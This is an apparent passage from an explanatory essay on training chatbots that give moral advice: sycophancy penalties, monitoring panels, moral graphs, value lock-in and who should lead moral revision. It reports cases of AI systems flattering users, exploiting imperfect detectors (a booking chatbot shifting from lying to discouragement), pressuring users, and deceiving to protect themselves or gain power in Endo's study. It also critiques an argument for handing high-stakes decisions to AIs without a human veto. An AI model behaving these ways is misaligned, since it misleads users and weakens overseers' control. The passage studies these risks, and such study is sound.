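The researchers took 156 dilemmas from four classic novels and used a logic program to check that no single action could satisfy both conflicting duties. A small Google model, Gemma-4 4B, wrote eight arguments about each dilemma from the point of view of an assigned moral theory, such as utilitarianism. The same model then compared every pair of arguments twice, once in each order. If its choice changed with the order, the pair counted as a tie. The arguments that won most often earned the highest reward.

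The judge wasn't a bad one. On arguments written by people, when it gave the same verdict in both orders, it agreed with human raters 78.5% of the time. But training on its verdicts had mixed results:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Changed its answer to an ambiguous dilemma when the options swapped places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Gave indirect advice | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Sided with whoever was telling the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
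| Accepted the user's framing of the problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Chose the right moral for a fable, out of five | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The model became more decisive. It used "must" and "should" more often, and the order of the options affected its verdicts less. But it was no more likely to question what a user told it. If the employee said that her manager had stolen a job from the rest of the team, the model would be more likely than before to give a firm verdict on the theft. If the manager then asked about the same events, it might take his side just as firmly.

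De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a model rewarded for reaching verdicts will use the nearest available premise, usually the one in the question, but they haven't tested this explanation. The evidence comes from one small model, trained once in each of three set-ups, and no person rated its new arguments. The increase in accepted framing is small, although it also appeared when a larger model scored the same answers.

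The result still shows the risk of measuring only whether a model gives stable answers, since a developer who did so would have seen a clear success. Four well-chosen examples in the prompt, with no training, made the original model even more stable (2.1%) but also raised its acceptance of users' framing to 29.0%.

### Rewarding what people can do alone

To improve people's moral judgement, a developer could reward a chatbot for how well its users judge unfamiliar cases without its help some weeks later. Pleasing users would then earn no reward in itself, so a chatbot that hands out verdicts or tells users how perceptive they are should score poorly unless they also learn something.

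This kind of reward seems to be untested, partly because it would require so much data. Comparing two versions of a chatbot could take 392 people per group, the same number as in the trial described earlier. Training needs far more data because it has to distinguish good replies from bad ones. Lambert describes one published recipe that used about a million pairs of replies, and running a million six-week follow-ups would be impractical.

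A developer could train a model to predict users' later performance from the conversation alone, and use its predictions as the reward. But this would recreate the original problem, because the chatbot could learn to hold conversations that raise the predicted score without improving later performance. It might also coach users to use phrases that score well on the rubric. And a chatbot rewarded only for teaching could frustrate someone who has to decide within days whether to complain.

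For these reasons, people's unaided performance is probably more useful for choosing between finished versions of a chatbot than for training them. A large company can afford to test a few hundred people per version. If the developer never uses the scores as a reward, the chatbot also cannot learn to inflate them.

### Penalties for flattery and pressure

The last remedy subtracts points for specific kinds of bad influence. Shapira and colleagues calculate the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement with false beliefs. For the two replies to the employee, that penalty is 0.9, the gap between their immediate scores. If only 0.5 were subtracted from the flattering reply, it would still lead by 4.0 to 3.6, and raters' predicted preference for it would fall only from 0.71 to 0.60. Subtracting 0.9 would make the scores equal, and the trained chatbot would flatter her exactly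 as often as the starting model did.

Their penalty therefore prevents flattery from getting worse but doesn't remove the flattery that was already there. Calculating a separate penalty for each question would be impractical, so they also describe a single penalty for all questions, which would be too small for some and too large for others. They cite earlier work in which a penalty of this kind reduced sycophancy, but they haven't tested their own version.

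A penalty also requires a way to detect the behaviour it penalises. Shapira and colleagues point out that agreement can be implicit, for example in what a reply leaves out, and that a model trained against an imperfect detector may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes. The booking chatbot did something similar when it moved from lying to discouragement.

The penalty is harder to apply to moral questions because it depends on knowing that the user's belief is false, and nobody has an agreed correct answer about the promotion. Penalising all agreement would produce a chatbot that argued with people who were right. A developer could instead present each dispute twice, once as the employee would tell it and once as the manager would, with the same facts in both. If the chatbot tells each of them that they were right and the other was wrong, it has contradicted itself, and the developer can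 penalise that without knowing who was right. The developer would also have to check that the chatbot hadn't learned to avoid the penalty by never taking a side.

Training needs a separate penalty for pressure, because a chatbot can pressure people without flattering them. It might invent a deadline, play on the employee's guilt, or keep returning to a point she has already rejected. Nobody seems to have published results for such a penalty in moral conversations.

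Treating both as limits would also be safer than combining them into one total, where a reply that people like enough can make up for some pressure. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* suggests something similar for its chatbot that kept saying goodbye. The chatbot would pursue "love" reactions only among replies that already score well for helpfulness.

### A training specification

The table sets out one way of combining these remedies. Each group of raters has a different weakness, and each can stop the training.

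| Who rates | When | What they rate | What stops training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside raters, recruited at random and paid to stay off the chatbot | A month after the conversation, when more of the facts are known | Pairs of possible replies, without knowing which one the user received | They and regular users begin to disagree about a fixed set of old replies |
| A separate panel | The same week | Pressure, invented facts, and siding with both parties to one dispute | Any of these is more common than in the starting model, either overall or among vulnerable users |
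| Users | At once, and again after a month | Whether the chatbot described the situation fairly, and what it left out | The first ratings rise while the later ones fall |
| Scorers who don't know which version each person used | Six to eight weeks after the last conversation | Unaided answers to new cases | Users score worse than people who had no chatbot |

Only the outside raters' choices train the preference model. The raters should read what the user later learned, and the other party's account if both sides consent. They will know the consequences of only one of the two replies, but learning, for example, that the two stronger candidates turned down the job helps them judge both. The panel's findings limit which replies the chatbot may learn from. The other two sets of ratings never enter the reward, so they remain an independent check.

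The panel has to look for vulnerable users deliberately. If one conversation in 300 involves severe vulnerability, a random sample of 3,000 would contain about ten. If the chatbot put pressure on 5% of these users, ten conversations would have only a 40% chance of including at least one case, while 60 would have a 95% chance. The failed filters in Williams and colleagues' experiments suggest that the panel might also fail to recognise the pressure in conversations it reviewed.

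The specification therefore checks both what the chatbot does and what happens to people. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) separately measures how often a model uses manipulative tactics and whether people's beliefs and behaviour change, in experiments on public policy, finance and health in the United States, Britain and India. Either kind of evidence should be enough to stop training, because a tactic that fails on current users may work on later ones, and a harmful change in users may come from a tactic the panel doesn't recognise.

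Some checks will fail only because ratings vary by chance. Before training, the developer should write down how large a difference counts as a failure. If a check fails, the developer should pause training and repeat the check on new conversations. If it fails again, the developer should go back to the last version that passed and change the reward before continuing.

The written plan should also specify that a system's popularity with users can't override a failed check. After withdrawing its GPT‑4o update, OpenAI committed to blocking releases over problems such as deception and unreliability, even when trials with users look good. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it promised to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, but measuring satisfaction wouldn't reveal that a chatbot had changed users' standards.

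## Letting people and AI systems revise moral standards together

A chatbot that never changed anyone's standards would pass most of these checks, but it would leave mistaken standards in place along with good ones. If slaveholders had trained one on their own ratings, it would have defended slavery for as long as they did. Some researchers therefore hope for a cycle in which people and AI systems improve each other. People say what they value, and the system learns from them and helps them notice something they had missed. They then revise their values, and the system learns from the revised values.

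Suppose the employee's firm gives all its staff a chatbot and retrains it every year on their feedback. At first, most staff think a manager may hire any relative who can do the job. The chatbot learns to say so, but it also asks managers who else will hear about the vacancy. Many find this a good question, and a year later most staff think the firm should advertise every job. The next version starts from that view, and somebody brings up the unpaid internships that only well-off families can afford.

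The same steps can entrench a mistake. If 60% of staff approve of hiring relatives and the chatbot repeats the majority view, some of the other 40% may take its answer as a sign that they were wrong. Approval might rise to 70% in the next round of feedback, although nobody has offered a new argument. Standards can also drift. If each version of the chatbot loosens the standards that staff use to judge the next one, the firm could end up tolerating open favouritism without anyone having chosen it.

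*Human-AI Coevolution* (Pedreschi, Pappalardo et al., 2023) describes this kind of loop in systems that recommend posts, products and routes. In one example, a simulation of police patrols, a program sent officers each day to the districts where it predicted the most crime. The officers found more crime where they patrolled, their reports went back into the program, and it kept sending them to the same places. Comparing the result with historical crime data exposed the error, but there is no equivalent record of what staff ought to think about nepotism.

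### The moral graph

In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) propose moral graph elicitation, a way to collect people's values together with the improvements people see in them. They tried it on 500 Americans chosen to match the population by age, sex and political affiliation.

Each participant picked one of three questions that someone might put to ChatGPT. One was from a Christian girl who was considering an abortion and asked what to do, one was from a parent whose son wouldn't do his homework, and one was from someone asking about the weapons rioters used on January 6. GPT-4 then interviewed the participant about how ChatGPT should respond. If the participant offered a slogan such as "abortion is murder", GPT-4 could ask what good thing the slogan was meant to protect, when the participant had lived by that value, or whom they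 admired for living by it.

GPT-4 turned the answers into a value card, which has a title, a short summary and a list of things to pay attention to when choosing. The list leaves out anything that is only a means to an end. For someone picking a restaurant to reconnect with an old friend, it would include whether the place allows an intimate conversation, but not whether it is open. If the employee said "hire on merit", her card might list "people who would be good at this job but would never hear about it". Participants could edit their cards, and 97% ended up with a card.

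GPT-4 wrote stories about people who moved from one value to another, such as a parent who shifted focus from inspiring discipline to igniting curiosity. Each participant then read three stories and voted on whether the person in each had become wiser. A person counted as wiser if the new value clarified what had mattered about the old one, or balanced it with something else, so that the person no longer needed the old one.

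Where most voters agreed, Klingefjord and colleagues drew an arrow from the less wise value to the wiser one and labelled it with the situation it applied to. The finished graph had 85 values and 100 arrows. They ranked the values with PageRank, Google's method for ranking web pages, in which an arrow counts for more if it comes from a highly ranked value. If some people judge B wiser than A and others judge C wiser than B, the first group's votes also help C.

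Afterwards, participants saw their own card beside two neighbours, one that others had voted wiser and one less wise. About 89% agreed that their card's position was fair. This suggests that people may accept the result, but it doesn't show that the result is wise. People on the losing side of an election can think it was fair and still believe that the voters chose badly. Each participant also judged only a small part of the graph.

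The stories are a bigger problem, because GPT-4 wrote them to make each move look like a gain in wisdom. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how far a convincing story can sway the vote. Reversing the stories for a random half of participants, as in the test for manipulation, would help show this. Those participants could read about a parent who stops trying to ignite curiosity and tries to inspire discipline instead.

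The best evidence that the graph identifies wisdom is a value called "Informed Autonomy". It was the most common value among participants who had had or considered an abortion, and it rose towards the top of the PageRank ranking as more votes came in. When Klingefjord and colleagues counted only direct votes, it slipped slightly. This suggests that the method can reflect relevant experience that a simple vote misses. But this is only one value, which came up in only 22% of 60 conversations, and people who have considered an abortion don't necessarily give good advice about one.

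The trial also asked how a chatbot should respond, which is easier to agree on than whether abortion is wrong. An earlier report on the trial, the Meaning Alignment Institute's *OpenAI x DFT*, describes Republicans and Democrats agreeing on values for ChatGPT's replies while still disagreeing about abortion. The employee's colleagues might likewise agree that a chatbot should ask who lost out from the promotion, but still disagree about whether it was wrong.

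The same report warns that participants had judged only the process, and that their satisfaction would probably fall once the graph had consequences that some of them disliked. The main gap is still the lack of evidence on how people respond to such consequences. A grant for Klingefjord, in *Wise AI*, was to pay for training an open model on these ideas, but the final report on the grant gives no results. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) uses the moral graph as an example of a broader approach, which it describes as "still mostly theoretical". All three designers of the graph co-wrote the paper, so it isn't an independent assessment.

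Edelman and colleagues point out that institutions can replace what people value with cruder metrics. A user's wish for meaningful connection can become "daily active users" for a platform and then "quarterly revenue" for investors. Similarly, a chatbot might learn that staff want everyone to have a fair chance, and the firm might turn this into a target for the percentage of jobs it advertises. Managers could then meet the target without giving everyone a fair chance, by advertising jobs they had already promised to relatives.

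### Nine centuries of changing values

The moral graph records values at a single point in time. In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) wanted AI systems to learn how values change over time. They collected 38 gigabytes of text from the 13th to the 21st century, nearly all in English, and trained a small and a large version of Llama 3 on each century's writing. The resulting 18 models stand in for people of the past. *ProgressGym* compares the models' values using 5,104 questions, grouped into 19 dimensions.

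An AI system then moves through history one century at a time and faces one of three tasks:

- Following: it has to match each century's values as they change.
- Predicting: it sees values only up to the present century, and scores better the closer it comes to those of later ones.
- Co-evolving: its answers become training material for the model that stands in for people, so each influences the other. The score depends on how closely that model's values come to resemble those of later centuries.

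The third task, co-evolving, is the closest to a laboratory version of the hoped-for cycle. Qiu and colleagues tested systems that learned only from the current century and others that also projected the trend forwards. With one training method, the best system with projection scored 38.96, compared with 36.65 without projection. But a system that used a different training method and no projection scored 38.65, so projection had no clear advantage. Qiu and colleagues call the results exploratory and report that their historical models reflected actual changes in values only to a limited extent.

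A deeper problem with the scoring is that the predicting and co-evolving tasks reward resemblance to later centuries, even though Qiu and colleagues say they make no assumption about the direction of moral progress. The Atlantic slave trade was far larger in the 18th century than in the 16th, so a system that anticipated the change would have been predicting a moral disaster. ProgressGym can test whether a system keeps up with changing values, but someone still has to judge which changes were improvements.

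### How a shared mistake becomes locked in

A successor paper, *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025), examines two of the ProgressGym researchers' concerns, feedback loops and the loss of alternatives. It defines "lock-in" as a state in which one set of beliefs becomes dominant and persistent while the alternatives fade. The paper explains lock-in with a mathematical model in which 100 people and one AI all estimate the same unknown quantity.

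Each person gets some evidence of her own, combines it with the AI's latest estimate and reports the result. The AI combines everyone's reports and announces a new estimate. Each person mistakenly treats this estimate as independent evidence, although it already includes her earlier report. She therefore counts her evidence twice, the AI learns from the inflated report, and everyone's confidence grows. Fresh evidence keeps arriving, but shared confidence grows so much faster that the evidence soon barely changes the estimate.

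Whether this happens depends on a simple product:

number of people × the AI's trust in each person × each person's trust in the AI

The group settles on the truth if the product is 1 or less, and becomes certain of something false if it is more than 1. A trust of 0.1 means treating an estimate as a tenth as precise as reported. With 100 people, trust of just over 0.1 in both directions is enough for lock-in.

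That makes lock-in look very easy, but the result depends on how the AI combines the reports. If it gave each of the 100 people a weight of 0.01, the product would equal each person's trust in the AI, and lock-in would require people to trust the AI more than themselves. Qiu and colleagues accept that people usually lower their trust as a group gets larger, and that fact-checking and other sources of knowledge work against lock-in. The model also assumes there is a true answer, so a constructivist could apply it to moral questions only for the facts behind a judgement, such as who applied for the job.

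Qiu and colleagues then simulated the process in ordinary language. GPT-4.1 Nano, a small model, played both 100 people with different opinions on a topic and an "authority" whose views came entirely from theirs. One topic was whether Ruth Bader Ginsburg, a justice of the US Supreme Court, had betrayed her ideals by not retiring sooner. Opinions began in two camps, and after 200 rounds nearly everyone was close to one end of the scale. Opinions on all four topics ended near an extreme. But the simulated people were instructed how far to trust the authority, and 100 copies of one model may agree far more readily than 100 people would.

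The evidence from real users is mixed. Qiu and colleagues analysed a year of conversations from 167,062 users of a website that gave access to ChatGPT. They measured the variety of concepts related to morality, politics or religion in users' messages. This variety fell over the year among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards after each of the three model updates they could study. When they followed the most active users individually, all six measures pointed to a loss of variety after updates, but only two of the results were statistically significant.

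An update could change what people use a chatbot for without changing what they believe. People can also mention fewer topics and still disagree as much as before about each one. Qiu and colleagues call this early-stage evidence and ask for randomised trials. A company could easily run one by giving each new version to a random half of its users a few months before the rest.

### How AI that enforces cooperation can undermine it

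In the lock-in model, people change their beliefs. A population's standards can also change without anyone changing their mind, if people with some values do better than people with others. Ao and Wu (2026) show in *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* how a well-meant AI could cause this.

Suppose firms exchange references for job applicants. Two firms that write honest references earn 3 points each. If both exaggerate to get rid of weak staff, each earns 1. A firm that exaggerates to an honest partner earns 5, and the partner earns 0. Some firms are selfish and always exaggerate if they can. The others are cooperators, who are glad to be honest if they expect honesty in return but can't tell which firms are selfish. With Ao and Wu's illustrative numbers, cooperators will risk being honest only if they make up at least half of all firms.

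Now suppose a firm can let a "moral AI" that cannot exaggerate write its references, and other firms can see that it has done so. Cooperators who deal with this firm know they will get an honest reference, so they write one in return. Honest exchange becomes possible once cooperators make up more than a sixth of firms. But selfish firms can also see who uses the moral AI, and they exploit it.

Ao and Wu assume that whichever type earns more becomes more common over time. The table, calculated from their formulas, shows what happens as the share of cooperators among firms falls from 40%. Without the moral AI, every firm in these rows would exaggerate and earn 1.

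| Cooperators among all firms | Cooperators who use the moral AI | Average earnings of cooperators | Average earnings of selfish firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 70% | 1.31 | 2.12 |
| 30% | 53% | 1.10 | 1.64 |
| 20% | 20% | 0.98 | 1.16 |
| 17% | 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

At first both cooperators and selfish firms earn more than they would without the AI, so a short trial would look like a success. But selfish firms gain more, so cooperators become rarer, until nobody wants the moral AI and honest exchange disappears. Without the AI, cooperators would have had no chance to act on their values, but they would have stayed at 40% because all firms would have earned the same.

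If the AI sometimes fails to stop its user from exaggerating, it remains attractive for longer and cooperators decline even further. It loses its appeal sooner, and more cooperators remain, if other firms sometimes can't see who is using it.

The outcome can change if firms have the right to refuse any partner that doesn't use the moral AI. One stable arrangement is then for all firms, including selfish ones, to use it, because they can't get honest references any other way. In that arrangement, all firms earn 3 and cooperators stop declining. But Ao and Wu show that other stable arrangements still favour selfish firms. If refusing a partner is worth 0.5 points, for example, selfish firms can have the advantage even when cooperators make up only 8% to 17% of firms. Without the right to refuse, no firm would use the moral AI in that range. Which arrangement emerges depends on what firms expect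 of one another, so an industry-wide rule might help by setting those expectations.

Nobody has tested this on real people or firms. The model leaves out reputation, repeated dealings and the possibility that using an honest system makes people more honest, all of which could protect cooperators.

### Who should lead

One view is that each person must discover her own values, with AI at most asking questions, as in Lara's Socratic design. Merely deferring to AI would leave her unprepared for the next case. Her independent judgement also helps everybody else, because in the lock-in model the evidence people gather for themselves is the only new information. Klingefjord and colleagues point out that parents, doctors and others learn values from their own situations, and that averaging everyone's opinions would lose those values.

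One objection to relying on personal discovery is that other people can suffer while someone is still working out her values. Enslaved people could not be expected to wait until each slaveholder had realized that slavery was wrong. Personal discovery is a good way to decide what to believe, but it can't be the only limit on what people do to one another.

The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, takes nearly the opposite view and argues that AIs should eventually make most high-stakes decisions. These AIs would revise their values in response to moral arguments instead of preserving today's values. Nearly all past societies did things that now seem appalling, the blogger argues, and it would be suspicious if ours were an exception. AIs could become wiser, kinder and quicker than people. Having them only advise wouldn't be enough, because people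 would ignore the most unwelcome advice, which is the advice they would need most. The blogger also opposes giving people a veto, comparing it to letting a beginner overrule the chess champion Magnus Carlsen.

Bentham's Bulldog proposes doing this only once the AIs are free of hidden aims, consistent, good at philosophy, willing to keep changing their minds, and proven on smaller decisions. An early handover should also be reversible through some legal process.

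Anyone can check who won a chess game, but there is no comparable way to check whether a moral decision was right. Bentham's Bulldog suggests asking professional philosophers whether an AI is better at philosophy than the best people. Their judgement would be more informed than users' approval, but there would still be no independent result to check it against.

Good moral reasoning may not lead to good conduct either. In Endo's small study, *Vertical Moral Growth for Robust Alignment*, training on 50 dilemmas raised every model's reasoning towards Kohlberg's highest stage. Endo also tested the models on 40 prompts that permitted them to deceive people in order to protect themselves or gain power. After training, GPT-4o's rate of deception in Japanese fell from 62.5% to 12.5%, but the larger Qwen3 model's rate rose from 22.5% to 37.5%. That rise could be due to chance, though the model sometimes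 defended manipulation as serving a higher ethical purpose. The models are now old, and Endo didn't train them all the same way, but the study still suggests that a handover shouldn't depend on how well an AI argues.

Bentham's Bulldog answers the worry about irreversibility by noting that people, too, have locked in harmful institutions for very long periods. But people have also overthrown many of them, and it would be much harder to take power back from AIs that were more capable than everyone else and didn't want to return it. Another suggested safeguard is to act only when AIs from several companies agree. This would make it harder for one company to seize control, but AIs trained on much the same text could make the same mistake.

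A third answer is that the public should decide, through elections, legislatures or something like the moral graph. People affected by the decisions would have a say in them and could change them later. Klingefjord and colleagues note that small teams at large companies currently decide which values a chatbot should follow. Pedreschi and colleagues argue that the problems of the feedback loop can't be solved without legal and political intervention, because its effects extend well beyond any one user.

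However, majorities have supported terrible policies, and any process leaves somebody out. The moral graph trial included only Americans, and no vote includes animals or people not yet born. Public processes are also slow. Edelman and colleagues observe that democratic feedback takes years or decades, while technology changes much faster.

For now, it would be sensible to let the employee make up her own mind about nepotism, and to let public processes set limits on a chatbot that millions of people use. AIs could propose new moral arguments without the power to act on them. Bentham's Bulldog would object that people will ignore some of the best arguments, and they probably will. But until someone can reliably test an AI's moral judgement, it is safer for people to be able to reject its advice, because they can return to good advice later but may be unable to undo the results of bad advice.

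### What to monitor across a population

Whoever leads the revision, somebody should track how moral judgements change across the whole population. A company or regulator could ask a random sample of people about the same set of cases every year and record both their verdicts and their reasons. If verdicts stay equally divided but everyone starts giving the same two reasons, the population has lost variety in its moral reasoning, which a count of verdicts would not show.

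A loss of moral diversity can be good, as when almost everyone came to condemn slavery. It is a warning sign if people also stop responding to evidence. To check for this, the tester could give a random half of the sample a new fact that counts against the common view, such as evidence that a firm's referral scheme shuts out better candidates. If such facts changed many minds one year but hardly any a few years later, while diversity was falling, lock-in would be a serious possibility.

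To check whether changes are reversible, the tester could pay a random group of users to stop using the system for several months. If a wide range of views returned, the system had probably been keeping opinion narrow. If it didn't return, people might have learned something or might have become unable to change their views, and their reasons and their response to new facts would help to show which. The tester could also see how people behave without the AI and how many want it back, which bears on Ao and Wu's worry. The developer should keep old versions of the system and practise restoring them, and someone outside the company should be able to order a restoration.

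Setting up comparison groups is the hardest part. Pedreschi and colleagues describe an experiment in which Twitter kept one group of users on a chronological feed and gave another group personalised recommendations. The personalised feed amplified political messages, and mainstream right-wing parties benefited more than left-wing ones.

With a chatbot, such groups are hard to keep separate because moral views spread between people. An employee who never uses it may still pick up its opinions from colleagues. It would be better to randomly assign whole workplaces, schools or towns, but this takes more people, because those in the same place tend to resemble one another. Each group needed 392 people in the earlier calculation. With 40 people from each workplace and a modest resemblance between colleagues (a correlation of 0.05), it would need about 1,160 people from 29 workplaces. The tester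 should recruit workplaces early, before it becomes hard to find ones that don't already use such a system.

All this depends on records that companies rarely share. Pedreschi and colleagues want data from every round of the feedback loop on what the system recommended, how people reacted, and how the company used those reactions in retraining. Researchers who can't get this data could still run smaller trials. Qiu and colleagues suggest a browser extension that changes a chatbot's replies for randomly chosen volunteers, which would let outsiders test the chatbot's influence without the company's help.
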